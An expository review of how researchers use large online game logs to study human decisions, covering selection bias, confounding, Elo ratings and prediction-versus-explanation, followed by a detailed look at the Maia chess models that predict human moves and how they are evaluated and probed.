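# Behavioural Prediction from Large Observational Game Logs: Uses and Pitfalls for Studying Human Decision-Making

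## What game logs record and how they can mislead

Online games automatically record play, and researchers in psychology, economics and computer science use those records to study how people make decisions. Some want to predict behaviour, such as which move a chess player will make next or whether a beginner will come back tomorrow. Others want to test a theory of why people behave as they do. These records are attractive because a popular game has millions of players, some of whom have played for years, while a laboratory study may have a hundred participants.

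A game log is the software's automatic record of what players did during ordinary play. Logs are observational data because the researcher did not assign the conditions people played under. Players chose when to log on and how long to stay, and the software usually selected their opponents. Most of the ways a log can mislead result from those choices.

### What is in a log and what is missing

For each game, an online chess site typically stores the two account names and their ratings, the time limit, every move in order, the time left on each clock and the result. Games with moving characters produce much denser records. Lu and Barbour (2026), in *pixelLOG*, describe logging software they built for research in Minecraft, a game in which players build and explore a world of blocks. The software writes one file per session, with a player ID and the start and end times. It records the position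 of the player's character and the direction it faces 20 times a second, or more often if the researcher chooses. Slower-changing facts, such as the surrounding terrain, need checking only once a second or less often. The software also records discrete events, such as the player breaking a block, eating or taking damage.

Game companies collect similar data for their own purposes. Zendle and Drachen (2023), in *How we can use massive-scale game data about play to transform business*, point out that this telemetry, the stream of reports that a game sends back to its maker, covers the player's device as well as the play, and that companies keep most of it private. Researchers study the games whose owners share data, so the sample is selected by game before it is selected by player. Chess is common in this literature partly because large archives of chess games are public. For most commercial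 titles, outside researchers have no event files. Munneke, Anthony and Corbett (2026), in *Prêt-à-Jouer*, suggest recording the screen and tracking the player's eyes instead, which recovers some of the detail but not the scale.

Even a dense log omits much that a psychologist would want. It seldom includes a player's age or education, and when it does, they are self-reported. It records the move a player made and how long they took, but not the alternatives they considered, or whether they were trying to win, testing an opening or distracted. It also omits practice on other sites.

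An account does not always correspond to one person. A family may share an account, one player may hold several, and some players pass off a computer program's moves as their own. A player who abandons one account and opens another appears in the data as two people, one who quit and one who is an unusually skilled beginner.

### Why researchers want this data anyway

*From Players to Participants* (Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would take to match the sample size of Sea Hero Quest, a navigation game that scientists and a game studio designed together and that more than four million people played. Testing four million people in a laboratory for fifteen minutes each would take one full-time doctoral student 500 years and cost about 25 million euros in salary and another 40 million in payments to participants. Laboratory samples are also narrow. Of 311 samples in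 evolutionary psychology journals between 2015 and 2019, 80% were Western, whereas the geographic distribution of game players roughly matches that of the world's population.

Logs also cover much longer periods than laboratory experiments can. An experiment on learning usually lasts an hour or a few sessions, while a log can record hundreds of hours of play by the same account, starting with its first game.

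*Using games to understand the mind*, a perspective article by Allen, Brändle and colleagues (2024), argues that games suit the study of the mind because they are intuitive and fun. An intuitive game needs little instruction, so players bring their ordinary assumptions to it, and researchers can observe those assumptions in a richer setting than the usual laboratory task. A fun game attracts many more participants and lets researchers observe play itself and the motives behind it. Games are also more uniform than the rest of everyday life. Munneke and colleagues note that a given level usually presents the same scene and layout to everyone who enters it.

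Allen and colleagues weigh these advantages against drawbacks, and their recommendations concern games as experimental tools, where the researcher has some control over the design. Researchers have little control over an existing commercial game. Developers want a game to flow and to please players, while researchers want to vary one thing at a time and know exactly what the player faced. Salouhou and colleagues attribute much of the disappointment with games in research to this mismatch.

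Some problems remain even in games that scientists design. Volunteers tend to be people who already like games or science, and only a fraction stay active beyond the first month. In a cognitive game called Tunnel Runner, frequent and infrequent gamers did equally well on simple reaction times, but the infrequent gamers gave less precise and less valid data on harder tasks, such as switching between rules. Sea Hero Quest had millions of players, but only a couple of African countries had enough of them for analysis.

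A large sample can reduce some of these problems. An app with four classic psychological tasks drew over 20,000 users within a month and reproduced the established laboratory effects, despite the distractions of using a phone at home. Random errors average out as records accumulate, but errors that all lean in the same direction remain however large the log is.

### Who is in the data

Selection bias is error that arises when the people or moments in the data differ systematically from those the conclusion is about. For example, a log from a fast shooting game might show sixty-year-olds reacting almost as quickly as twenty-year-olds. The few sixty-year-olds who enjoy such games probably have unusually quick reactions, and the slower ones never installed the game.

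Dropout, when players leave the game, biases learning curves if leaving depends on performance. Suppose three players always score 10, 20 and 30 points, for an average of 20. If the weakest player quits after ten games, the average rises to 25, and when the middle one quits it rises to 30, although no player has improved. Plotting only the players who stayed to the end removes the false rise in this example, but the curve then describes only those players, who may differ from the rest in how fast they learn. Leaving can also depend on a single result. Players of the online game Axon, for example, tended to quit after high scores.

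Keeping only the stayers is one example of a wider error that statisticians call conditioning on a consequence. Imagine 4,000 players. Half are gifted and half practise hard, with no connection between the two, so each of the four combinations has 1,000 players. Suppose that either gift or hard practice is enough to reach a rating of 2000, and that players with neither never get there. A researcher downloads only the games of players rated at least 2000. Of the 2,000 hard workers in this download, half are gifted, as in the full population. Of the 1,000 who practise little, all are gifted, because the others did not reach 2000. Practice and talent are therefore negatively correlated in the download, although they are unrelated among all players.

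Real thresholds are less sharp and the false association is usually weaker, but it runs in the same direction whenever talent and practice each help a player pass the threshold. Filtering the data is enough to produce it, even in a careful analysis. Filters such as "players with at least 100 games", "accounts active for a year" and "rated above 1500" look like routine data cleaning, but whether a player passes them can depend on the behaviour under study.

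How much damage can a slight bias do in a large log? The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave an exact answer for averages. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a whole population in which each person has some outcome, such as hours of sleep last night. Let f be the share of the population that appears in the data, σ the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ the correlation between appearing in the data and the outcome. Then:

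error of the sample mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Each person gets a marker, which is 1 if they appear in the data and 0 if not. The average outcome in the data equals the population average of marker times outcome, divided by f, the share of the population in the data. Subtracting the population average of the outcome leaves the covariance of marker and outcome, divided by f. The covariance is their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations, and the marker's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). The difference between the two averages is therefore the correlation times the outcome's standard deviation times √((1 − f)/f). This identity does not assume random sampling and holds for any dataset whose values are correct.

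Random sampling matters because it keeps ρ tiny, typically around one divided by the square root of the population size. Without it, ρ can be any small number that people's habits happen to produce. Take a game with 100 million players and a log that covers 1 million of them, with ρ = 0.005. Here f is 0.01, so the error is 0.005 × √99 × σ, or about 0.05σ. A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of about σ/√n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, a shortcut that Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022), in *Six Statistical Senses*, also use:

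effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² = 0.0101 × 40,000 ≈ 404

For estimating this average, a million players are worth a random sample of about 404.

A correlation of 0.005 between having a trait and appearing in the log can bias an estimate by far more than its margin of error. Suppose half of all players have the trait, such as playing mostly after midnight. The log then includes about 1.05% of players with the trait and 0.95% of those without it, a gap hardly anyone would notice. It puts the share of players with the trait at 52.5% instead of 50%. The textbook margin of error for a million records is about a tenth of a percentage point, so the researcher will confidently report 52.5% and be wrong by about fifty standard errors. Meng's phrase for this is "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Ten million players out of a billion, with the same ρ, would still give an estimate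 only about as accurate as a random sample of 404.

The value 0.005 comes from Meng's comparison of a large survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between saying that one would vote for Donald Trump and appearing in the data. A correlation of that size reduces 2.3 million responses to an effective sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports the same problem in a poll on the 2024 election, where the effective samples for the biggest states were more than 99% smaller than the nominal ones. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) extends the formula to surveys with weighted answers, so it still applies after the usual corrections.

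Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because everyone in the data has the marker 1. Pollsters learn how wrong they were when the votes are counted, but game researchers rarely learn the true population average. They can only try several plausible values of ρ and see whether the conclusion holds for each.

Some uses of a log are still sound. The identity concerns averages for a specified population, and Meng insists that data quality always depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how often players on one chess site choose a certain opening, and who has every game from that site, has f = 1 and no error of this sort. The same archive may be a poor guide to how people in general plan ahead, because it is a biased sample for that question.

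### What else varied

A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so produces a misleading association between them. For example, players with expensive mice aim better in shooting games, but they also tend to play more hours, and practice improves aim regardless of the mouse.

This mistake is easy to make with game logs because players pick their own settings. Munneke and colleagues describe their earlier work on players who invert the vertical axis of the controller, so that pushing the stick forward tilts the view the other way. This preference was associated with how quickly people could rotate shapes in their minds. But people who think differently may choose a different setting, or years of using the setting may have changed how they think, and we can't tell which from a self-chosen preference. Munneke and colleagues propose assigning the setting next and measuring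 how performance and gaze respond.

When the confounder is the group a player belongs to, it can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. In the invented figures below, novices and experts play a strategy game against the same computer opponent and open either cautiously or aggressively.

| | Cautious opening | Aggressive opening |
|---|---|---|
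| Novices | 360 wins in 900 games (40%) | 30 wins in 100 games (30%) |
| Experts | 70 wins in 100 games (70%) | 540 wins in 900 games (60%) |
| Pooled | 430 wins in 1,000 games (43%) | 570 wins in 1,000 games (57%) |

Cautious play has a win rate ten percentage points higher than other play among both novices and experts. When the two groups are combined, its win rate is fourteen points lower, because novices play cautiously more often and also lose more often.

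Whether splitting the data is safer depends on how the groups were formed. If players were novices or experts before they chose an opening, skill is a confounder and the split figures are the ones to trust. If the analyst instead grouped players by the level they had reached after a year of playing one opening or the other, that level is partly a consequence of the opening, and splitting by it would repeat the error described above for 2000-rated players. The table would look the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know how the groups were formed to decide whether to split.

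### Ratings, and why win rates stay near one half

Many logs carry a measure of skill, which helps with both problems. The best known is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo: a number for playing strength, updated after each game, from which anyone can calculate the expected result of a game. For a player facing an opponent, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

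where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give E = 0.5. An advantage of 100 points gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, and 200 points give 76%. After the game the player's rating changes by K × (result − E), where K is a constant that sets the speed of adjustment. With K = 20, a win that the formula rated at 64% adds about 7 points, and a loss in the same game costs about 13. Some sites use refinements, such as the Glicko system, that also track how uncertain each rating is.

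The rating formula uses only the differences between players' ratings, so a rating of 1600 on one site may not indicate the same strength as 1600 on another. If everyone on a site improved by the same amount, the improvement would not change anyone's rating.

Ratings also determine matchmaking, the automatic pairing of players. Most sites pair people of roughly equal rating, which under the rating formula pushes everyone's win rate towards one half. Suppose a player climbs from 1200 to 1400 over 500 games against opponents who always match their current rating. With K = 20, gaining 200 points requires an average score of only 0.52 per game, against an expected 0.5. The player would now score 76% against the 1200-rated opponents they faced at the start, but they are no longer matched with players at that level.

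When a game matches players by rating, their win rates show almost no learning, because players who improve gain rating and then face stronger opponents. Win rates also hide other lasting changes in performance, such as those caused by a better mouse or a new baby. This is one reason why studies of chess logs often use a strong computer program to score individual moves instead of counting wins.

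### Predicting and explaining

Prediction here means stating what people will do in unseen cases from the same circumstances as the data. Explanation means stating what produces the behaviour, and so how it would change if the circumstances changed. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) complained in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* that social scientists have traditionally prized explanation and paid little attention to predictive accuracy. Computer scientists tend to put prediction ahead of explanation.

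Suppose a log shows that players usually log off after losing three games in a row, and a model uses this pattern to forecast departures very well. Players may leave because losing frustrates them, or because they are tired, which makes them both lose more and stop playing. Both explanations fit the log. Now suppose the company changes its matchmaking to give anyone who loses three games in a row an easy opponent. Players will stay longer if frustration was the cause, but leave as before if it was fatigue. The forecasting model cannot determine which will happen, because the log contains no players who were deliberately given an easy opponent after three losses.

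Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, classify studies by whether they focus on particular effects or on forecasting outcomes, and by whether their claims are meant to hold when someone intervenes or conditions change. Ordinary machine-learning prediction forecasts outcomes on the assumption that conditions stay the same. Conventional causal studies estimate the effect of an intervention but seldom check how well they forecast anything. Hofman and colleagues want more studies to combine the two by forecasting outcomes under conditions that the data did not include, which is a much harder test of a theory.

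The most direct way to test a causal claim drawn from game logs is to run an experiment, if the company agrees. Otherwise, a researcher can look for a natural experiment, in which an outside event or rule changes some players' conditions for reasons unrelated to their own choices. For example, a researcher could use a server failure that interrupted some players' winning streaks, as long as the failure was unrelated to how they were playing.

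Pure prediction is still useful. A chess coach who wants to know which mistake a 1300-rated student is likely to make next doesn't need a theory, and can use programs such as the Maia chess models, which predict human moves. A strong predictor also shows how much regularity there is in the behaviour for a theory to explain.

### How much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

Economists have turned that last idea into a number. Accuracy alone is hard to read: Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, observe that 55% would be a striking success for forecasting whether a share price goes up, and a dismal one for forecasting which way the Earth moves. People are somewhere in between, since even the same player in the same position does not always make the same move. Their measure, completeness, is the share of the achievable improvement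 in prediction, over a crude baseline, that a theory attains:

completeness = (baseline error − theory error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Suppose a card game offers four choices on every turn, so random guessing is wrong 75% of the time. A theory that players always take the biggest immediate gain is wrong 55% of the time, and the best possible forecast from the same information is wrong 35% of the time. The theory's completeness is (75 − 55)/(75 − 35), or 50%, which means it achieves half of the possible improvement over random guessing, even though it is wrong more often than right.

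The best achievable error is hard to estimate. Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table that records what people mostly did in each situation in one part of the data and predicts the same in the rest. This works when many people face each situation, as in an experiment with a fixed list of problems, but most chess positions beyond the opening occur only once. For those positions, a researcher has to use a good machine-learning model instead of the table, and if that model predicts less accurately than is possible, the theory will look more complete than it is.

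Completeness also depends on what information the forecaster can use. If the forecaster in the card game could see each player's past games, and this cut the best achievable error to 25%, the same theory's completeness would drop to 20/50, or 40%, even though its predictions had not changed.

A theory can also have high completeness because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Fudenberg and Liang (2020), in *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, therefore add a measure of restrictiveness. They generate random patterns of behaviour and measure how closely the theory can fit them when its free parameters are adjusted. A score of 1 means the theory fits these patterns no better than the crude baseline does, and 0 means it can fit them all exactly. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people value gambles, captured 91% of the achievable improvement on a set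 of real choices. Its restrictiveness was only 0.25, so part of that success reflects its flexibility.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, goes further and draws parameter values from the range that earlier studies support, without fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory then keeps 66% of its fitted completeness. The older expected-utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, keeps 85%. A rival called disappointment aversion keeps 3%, so nearly all its apparent success came from the fitting. The same concern applies to game logs, where millions of records make it easy to estimate many parameters. Good forecasts on fresh games from the same log rule out overfitting, but they don't show how much of the success comes from the theory and how much from the tuning.

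## Predicting the next chess move: the Maia models

Researchers have used chess logs to test how well a computer can predict individual human choices. They give a model a position from a real game and both players' ratings, and the model predicts the move the player made. Its move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which its first choice is the move played. An average position has at least 20 legal moves, so random guessing would be right about 5% of the time. Maia-3, the best general model of 2026, is right 57% of the time.

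### From weakened engines to one network for every rating

Chess engines, programs that play to win, are far stronger than any human, so chess sites weaken them for ordinary users, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they search. A weakened engine can lose as often as a club player while making quite different moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested how often engines choose the same moves as humans, using games from Lichess, a free chess site with a public archive, sorted into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. The engine Stockfish, at search depths from 1 to 15, matched 33% to 41% of the human moves. Even the shallow versions, which play badly, matched strong players better than weak ones. Leela, a neural-network engine that learns by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

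McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained networks of Leela's type on human games to predict the human's move. The result, Maia, consisted of nine networks, one per rating band, each trained on 12 million games. A Maia network assigns a probability to each move directly from the position, without looking ahead, and adding a small search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Each network was most accurate on players near its own band, with a peak of 51% to 53%. The 1900 network matched only 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players. Even so, any two of the nine networks chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, so much of what they learned is common to all these levels.

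An overlapping group of researchers released Maia-2 in 2024, replacing the nine networks with one. It takes the ratings of the player and the opponent as inputs, sorted into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which predicts the next move from the sequence of moves so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. A second version also searches ahead before choosing a move.

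### Maia-3

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built Maia-3 as a transformer, a neural network that compares every element of its input with every other. The elements are the 64 squares of the board. For each square, the input lists which piece, if any, stands there now and which stood there in each of the previous seven positions. The network also learns to adjust how strongly one square influences another depending on the position. For example, two squares on the same file influence each other more if one of them holds a rook.

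Ratings enter as lists of 128 numbers. The network learns one list for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them for any rating k in between:

list for k = γ × (list for 0) + (1 − γ) × (list for 5000), where γ = (5000 − k)/5000

The list for a 1500-rated player mixes 70% of the weak list with 30% of the strong one, and the mix for a 2000-rated player is 60% and 40%. The network receives one list for the player to move and one for the opponent. It then scores every pair of starting and destination squares and converts the scores into probabilities. A second output predicts the result of the game. CSSLab's *Maia-3*, the public release, lets users set both ratings. Its documentation describes the result forecast as a prediction about games between humans, so a position that an engine rates as lost can show decent winning chances at low ratings.

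Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games played from January 2023 to July 2025. In blitz, each player has 3 to 8 minutes for the whole game. They tested the model on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from 2022 blitz games. The parameters in this table are the adjustable numbers inside each network.

| Model | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% | 79 million |
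| Maia-3, middle version | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Maia-3, small version | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia, network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million |

Maia-3 predicts moves only slightly better than Allie, but it has less than a quarter of the parameters. Part of its gain over the older Maia models comes from the information it receives. When Monroe and colleagues trained the small version on the current position alone, it scored 54.0%. Adding seven earlier positions raised this to 55.4%, and adding 31 gave no further improvement. The best move in chess hardly ever depends on how the position arose, but earlier moves help with prediction because they reveal something about the player, such as a plan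 in progress or a habit of careless moves. They helped most at low ratings.

### Which moves the test includes

The 57.1% figure depends on which moves the researchers counted. They removed the first 10 moves of each game because players often know them by heart, which makes predicting them partly a matter of recall. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had left out the first five moves by each side for the same reason. But someone studying how players prepare would want to include those moves.

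The test also excludes every position after either player first has less than 30 seconds left, since hurried moves are noisier. The accuracy figure therefore describes blitz decisions by people who still had some time. Players who think for a long time early on run short of time sooner, so the late positions in the test come disproportionately from faster players who manage their time well.

Even among the moves that remain, some are much easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie without search matched 55.7% of all moves but 74% of castling moves and 87% of pawn promotions. Accuracy also rose as the game went on, so the same model would score higher on a test set with more endgames.

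Most Lichess games are between players of middling rating, so a network trained on the raw log would learn mostly from those games. For training, Monroe and colleagues therefore divided the ratings into 22 bins (below 600, twenty bins of 100 points up to 2600, and everything above) and drew roughly equal numbers of games from each. But the 884,049 test positions keep the mix of the original sample, so the average of 57.1% mostly reflects the levels at which people usually play. Only 205 of these positions were above 2850, too few for a useful estimate. For comparisons between skill levels, the researchers therefore added very low-rated and very high-rated games from August and September 2025.

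Some very high-rated Lichess accounts are chess engines. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found 1,127 accounts in a large sample of Lichess games that openly belonged to engines and 1,777 that the site had flagged for breaking its terms, mainly by cheating. Before filtering, these accounts made 59% to 77% of the moves in the 2900–3000 rating range and 76% to 98% above 3000, but almost none between 1000 and 2500. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's description of the Lichess archive as "virtually entirely composed of genuine human games" therefore holds for the club players they studied but not for the highest ratings. Monroe and colleagues report their largest gains on very strong play and mention no screening for engine accounts, so some of that gain may come from predicting engine moves.

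Carlson also found that Maia-3's rating input works poorly at high ratings. All training games above 2600 share one bin, so training provides little evidence about how a 2700-rated player differs from a 3200-rated one. In one middle-game position, raising the rating setting to 3200 cut the probability of the model's top move from 0.65 to 0.27, a change that the training data could not justify.

### Why no model can reach 100%

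If 60% of 1500-rated players choose move A in a position and 40% choose move B, a model that knows only the position and the rating does best by always predicting A, and it will be right 60% of the time. Over many positions, the highest accuracy such a model can reach is the average share of the most popular move. For example, if the most popular move gets 90% of choices in a third of positions and 45% in the rest, the highest possible accuracy is 60%.

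Few positions beyond the opening occur more than once, so the real ceiling on predictive performance for the test positions is unknown, and Maia-3's completeness can't be calculated without it. The best model's score is only a lower limit on that ceiling.

Monroe and colleagues believe that Maia-3 is already close to the highest possible accuracy at low and middle ratings, where it levels off at around 50%. They argue that weak play is simple to model but inconsistent, so a better network has little left to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn. A larger network helped several times more on strong play than on weak play, which fits this account but shows a limit only for networks with this kind of input.

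The ceiling on accuracy can rise when the model has more information. The 60–40 split could arise because each player sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, or because 60% of players always choose A and the others always choose B. In the second case, a model given each player's identity could be right every time. Some of the apparent randomness in a group may therefore come from stable differences between players, and researchers can test how much by modelling individual players.

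### Two models with the same accuracy

Accuracy measures only how often a model's top prediction matches the move played, and ignores the probability the model gave it. In the 60–40 position, a model that gives A and B their true probabilities and a model that gives A 99% and B 1% both predict A, so both are 60% accurate. But the second is badly wrong about the players, because it gives a 1% chance to a move they choose 40% of the time.

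The log score, or log-likelihood, makes the difference visible. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the move the player actually made, averaged over positions. A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower numbers are worse. The expected scores are:

- true probabilities: 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.67
- 99% sure of A: 0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01 = −1.85

The overconfident model gains a little each time a player chooses A and loses heavily each time a player chooses B. On average, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities, so a model cannot improve its score by exaggerating them.

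Accuracy and the log score also give different results on real data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) compared Maia and Maia-2 on 110 players. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 51.3% and 51.5%, but Maia's perplexity was 5.45 and Maia-2's was 4.53. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log score, so lower is better. A model that always gave the move played a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5. Maia-2 therefore gave higher probabilities, on average, to the moves people played, even though its top prediction was right hardly more often than Maia's.

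### Models of single players

If some of the apparent randomness in moves comes from differences between people, a model trained on one person's games should predict that person better. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a Maia network separately for each player, continuing its training on that player's games. Their test left out each side's first five moves.

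| Games by the player | Nearest standard Maia | Model tuned to the player |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games the tuned model was worse than the standard one, probably because it overfitted the small sample. With 5,000 games it was better, and it kept improving with more. Memorised positions do not explain this, because by the fifteenth move of each side only 0.02% of positions had occurred in the player's training games, yet the tuned models stayed ahead throughout the game. They also predicted the player's mistakes better.

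The main results come from 400 players with at least 20,000 games each, a nearly constant rating and accounts more than a year old. People who play that much at a steady strength may well have more regular habits than others. Tang and colleagues point out that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played even 5,000 games.

Their own system, Maia4All, needs far fewer games. It first adapts Maia-2 to a set of very active players from every skill level, called prototypes, and learns a list of numbers to represent each one. A second network then uses a newcomer's games to find the prototypes who play most like the newcomer, and averages their lists. Fine-tuning adjusts only this averaged list. With about 20 games from a player, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, while fine-tuning Maia-2 directly on the same games raised it only to 51.9%. However, the researchers simulated newcomers by using only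 some of the games of players with longer histories, so the test does not show how well the method works for people who have played only 20 games.

Personal models can also identify people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 personal models on games by one of the 400 players and picked the model that predicted the moves best. With 100 games, this identified the right player 98% of the time, against 0.25% for random guessing. The right model's advantage on any one move is small, but it accumulates over many moves. If the right model matches 55% of moves and a wrong one 50%, then over 100 games, or about 4,000 moves, the right model would match an average of 2,200 moves and the wrong one 2,000. If moves are independent, chance typically shifts each count by only about 32, so a wrong model would rarely match more moves than the right one.

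Openings provide much of the information that identifies a player. With 10 games per player, the method was right 86% of the time using all moves, 47% without each side's first five moves, and 11% without each side's first fifteen. With 100 games per player, it was still right 55% of the time without the first fifteen. So players have recognisable habits beyond their openings, but detecting them takes more games. Mistakes are especially informative. Using only moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, the researchers identified 98.9% of players.

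Tang and colleagues identified players with 89% accuracy among 1,100 candidates with about 20 games each, after leaving out the opening moves. Removing usernames therefore does not make chess records anonymous, which is a privacy problem for anyone working with game logs. The same method might, however, help researchers detect when two accounts in their data belong to one person.

Some of the unpredictability of weak players may come from differences between people. Carlson fitted 32 numbers to each of 3,922 players rated between 1000 and 2500. This improved the log score by 0.28% in the strongest group and 1.39% in the weakest, so knowing the player helps more where play is less regular. Both gains are small, so either most of the variation is within each player, as Monroe and colleagues suppose, or 32 numbers per player are too few to capture the differences between players.

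### Does accuracy penalise variability?

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that move accuracy penalises natural human variability and does not measure whether a model's overall play resembles the player's. In a position where a group of players chooses move A 60% of the time and move B 40% of the time, a simulated player that chooses at random in those proportions behaves exactly like the group, but it matches the human's move in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. A model that always plays A matches 60%, although nobody's play is that uniform.

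They tested an alternative on 16 leading twentieth-century players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, by tuning Maia-2 to each player and then adding a search. Accuracy was 45.0% for plain Maia-2, 45.5% after tuning and 26.3% with search added. They also compared the overall pattern of moves. They represented each move, using the boards before and after it, as a point on a two-dimensional map and divided the map into 225 cells. They then measured how differently the player's moves and the model's moves were spread over the cells, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap. By this measure, the version with search was closest to the players, at 0.101, compared with 0.141 after tuning alone and 0.159 for plain Maia-2.

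The new measure distinguishes between players. Two samples of the same player's games differed by at most 0.069, and samples from different players by at least 0.101. But the best model was, on average, about as far from its target as the two most similar players were from each other. The researchers warn that search may smooth out the pattern without making it more faithful to the player. A more basic problem is that a grid of 225 cells puts many different moves in the same cell, so a model can come close to the right totals while getting most individual decisions wrong. The log score is a better answer to the complaint, because it rewards realistic variability in each position.

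Models of individual players can also be tested on whole games. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against people outside the group. Hanna then had the models play each other and compared these games with 1,609 real games between the eight, all held out of training. One modelling method mainly brought the shares of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones, while the other mainly made the choice of openings more realistic. With the second method, matching each model to its own player gave the closest fit on openings of all 40,320 possible assignments.

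The models had therefore learned something about each person that carried over to new opponents. The recovery was only partial, and the comparison is rough because some pairs had just 25 real games and the simulated players could neither resign nor agree to a draw. Hanna also used Stockfish to steer the simulated players away from poor moves, so their results depend on Stockfish as well as the learned habits.

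### What the models explain

Maia-3 predicts what people with a given rating will do. Monroe and colleagues make a different kind of claim when they suggest also using such models to capture the path players take as they improve.

Suppose a coach gives Maia the same position at ratings of 1200 and 1600, and the predicted move changes from taking a pawn to defending the king. This is a difference between two groups of people. The 1600-rated group includes people who learned as children, people who were stronger last year and people who reached 1600 within weeks of starting. The coach therefore can't tell from the predictions what a 1200-rated adult will play after a year of lessons, or whether the lessons will work. A first check would be to follow accounts that rise from 1200 to 1600 and see whether their moves change as the model's predictions do, though this would cover only the players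 who rose. Measuring the effect of training requires assigning some players to train and others not to.

The models can still help to test theories when researchers compare versions given different information. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much of chess expertise is recognising good moves and how much is calculating ahead. Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players do. Carlson used Maia-3, which does not search, as a stand-in for recognition, and added a small network that adjusted the probabilities of its 16 most likely moves. Carlson trained one version of this network with Stockfish's evaluations of those moves and one without them, on identical data. The evaluations improved the log score by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900, by 5.1% for 2900–3000 and by 9.6% above 3000. In the board game Go, a similar comparison showed almost no benefit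 for amateurs but about 2% for professionals. The professionals' benefit was much the same in games from 2014–15, before strong Go programs existed, as in games from 2025, so it is unlikely to come from players imitating computers.

Carlson concludes that experts check a few candidate moves by calculation, which a model of pure recognition does not capture. The results fit this conclusion, but engine evaluations help predict any player who finds good moves, whether by calculation or recognition. A grandmaster may recognise at once that a move fails when Maia-3, which had little training data above 2600, does not detect it. Carlson partly addresses this by showing that adding more high-level games, without the evaluations, improved predictions by only about half a percent.

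In Carlson's results, the evaluations improved the log score by 41% in positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a mistake and the human found the engine's best move. The averages over all positions are better evidence, because Carlson selected these positions partly by what the human went on to do. Any model that shifts probability towards the engine's choice must do better on them, and the evaluations made predictions worse in positions where the human chose something else.

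### How Maia-2 imitates weaker players

When Maia-2 receives a low rating, it predicts worse moves. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, looked inside the network to find out how. The low rating might stop the network from representing information about the position, such as a threat to the queen, or it might only reduce that information's influence on the choice of move.

Researchers selected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest ratings, then switches to the best move as the rating rises and doesn't switch back. They defined a blunder as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. With these positions, they could hold the board and the network fixed and change only the rating.

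To find out what the network represents, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the board from the network's internal activity. They tested 172 such facts, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once, or whether a piece on a certain square has more attackers than defenders. The probes were correct about 96% of the time, with little difference between the lowest and highest ratings. Probes trained at one rating also worked almost as well at the others.

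Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which converts internal activity into moves, separately for each of 71 kinds of fact. On new positions of the same sort, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A last layer trained only on activity from the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% at ratings below 1200, so the same last layer can use activity from both settings. They also strengthened internal features related to the relevant fact, without retraining Maia-2. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

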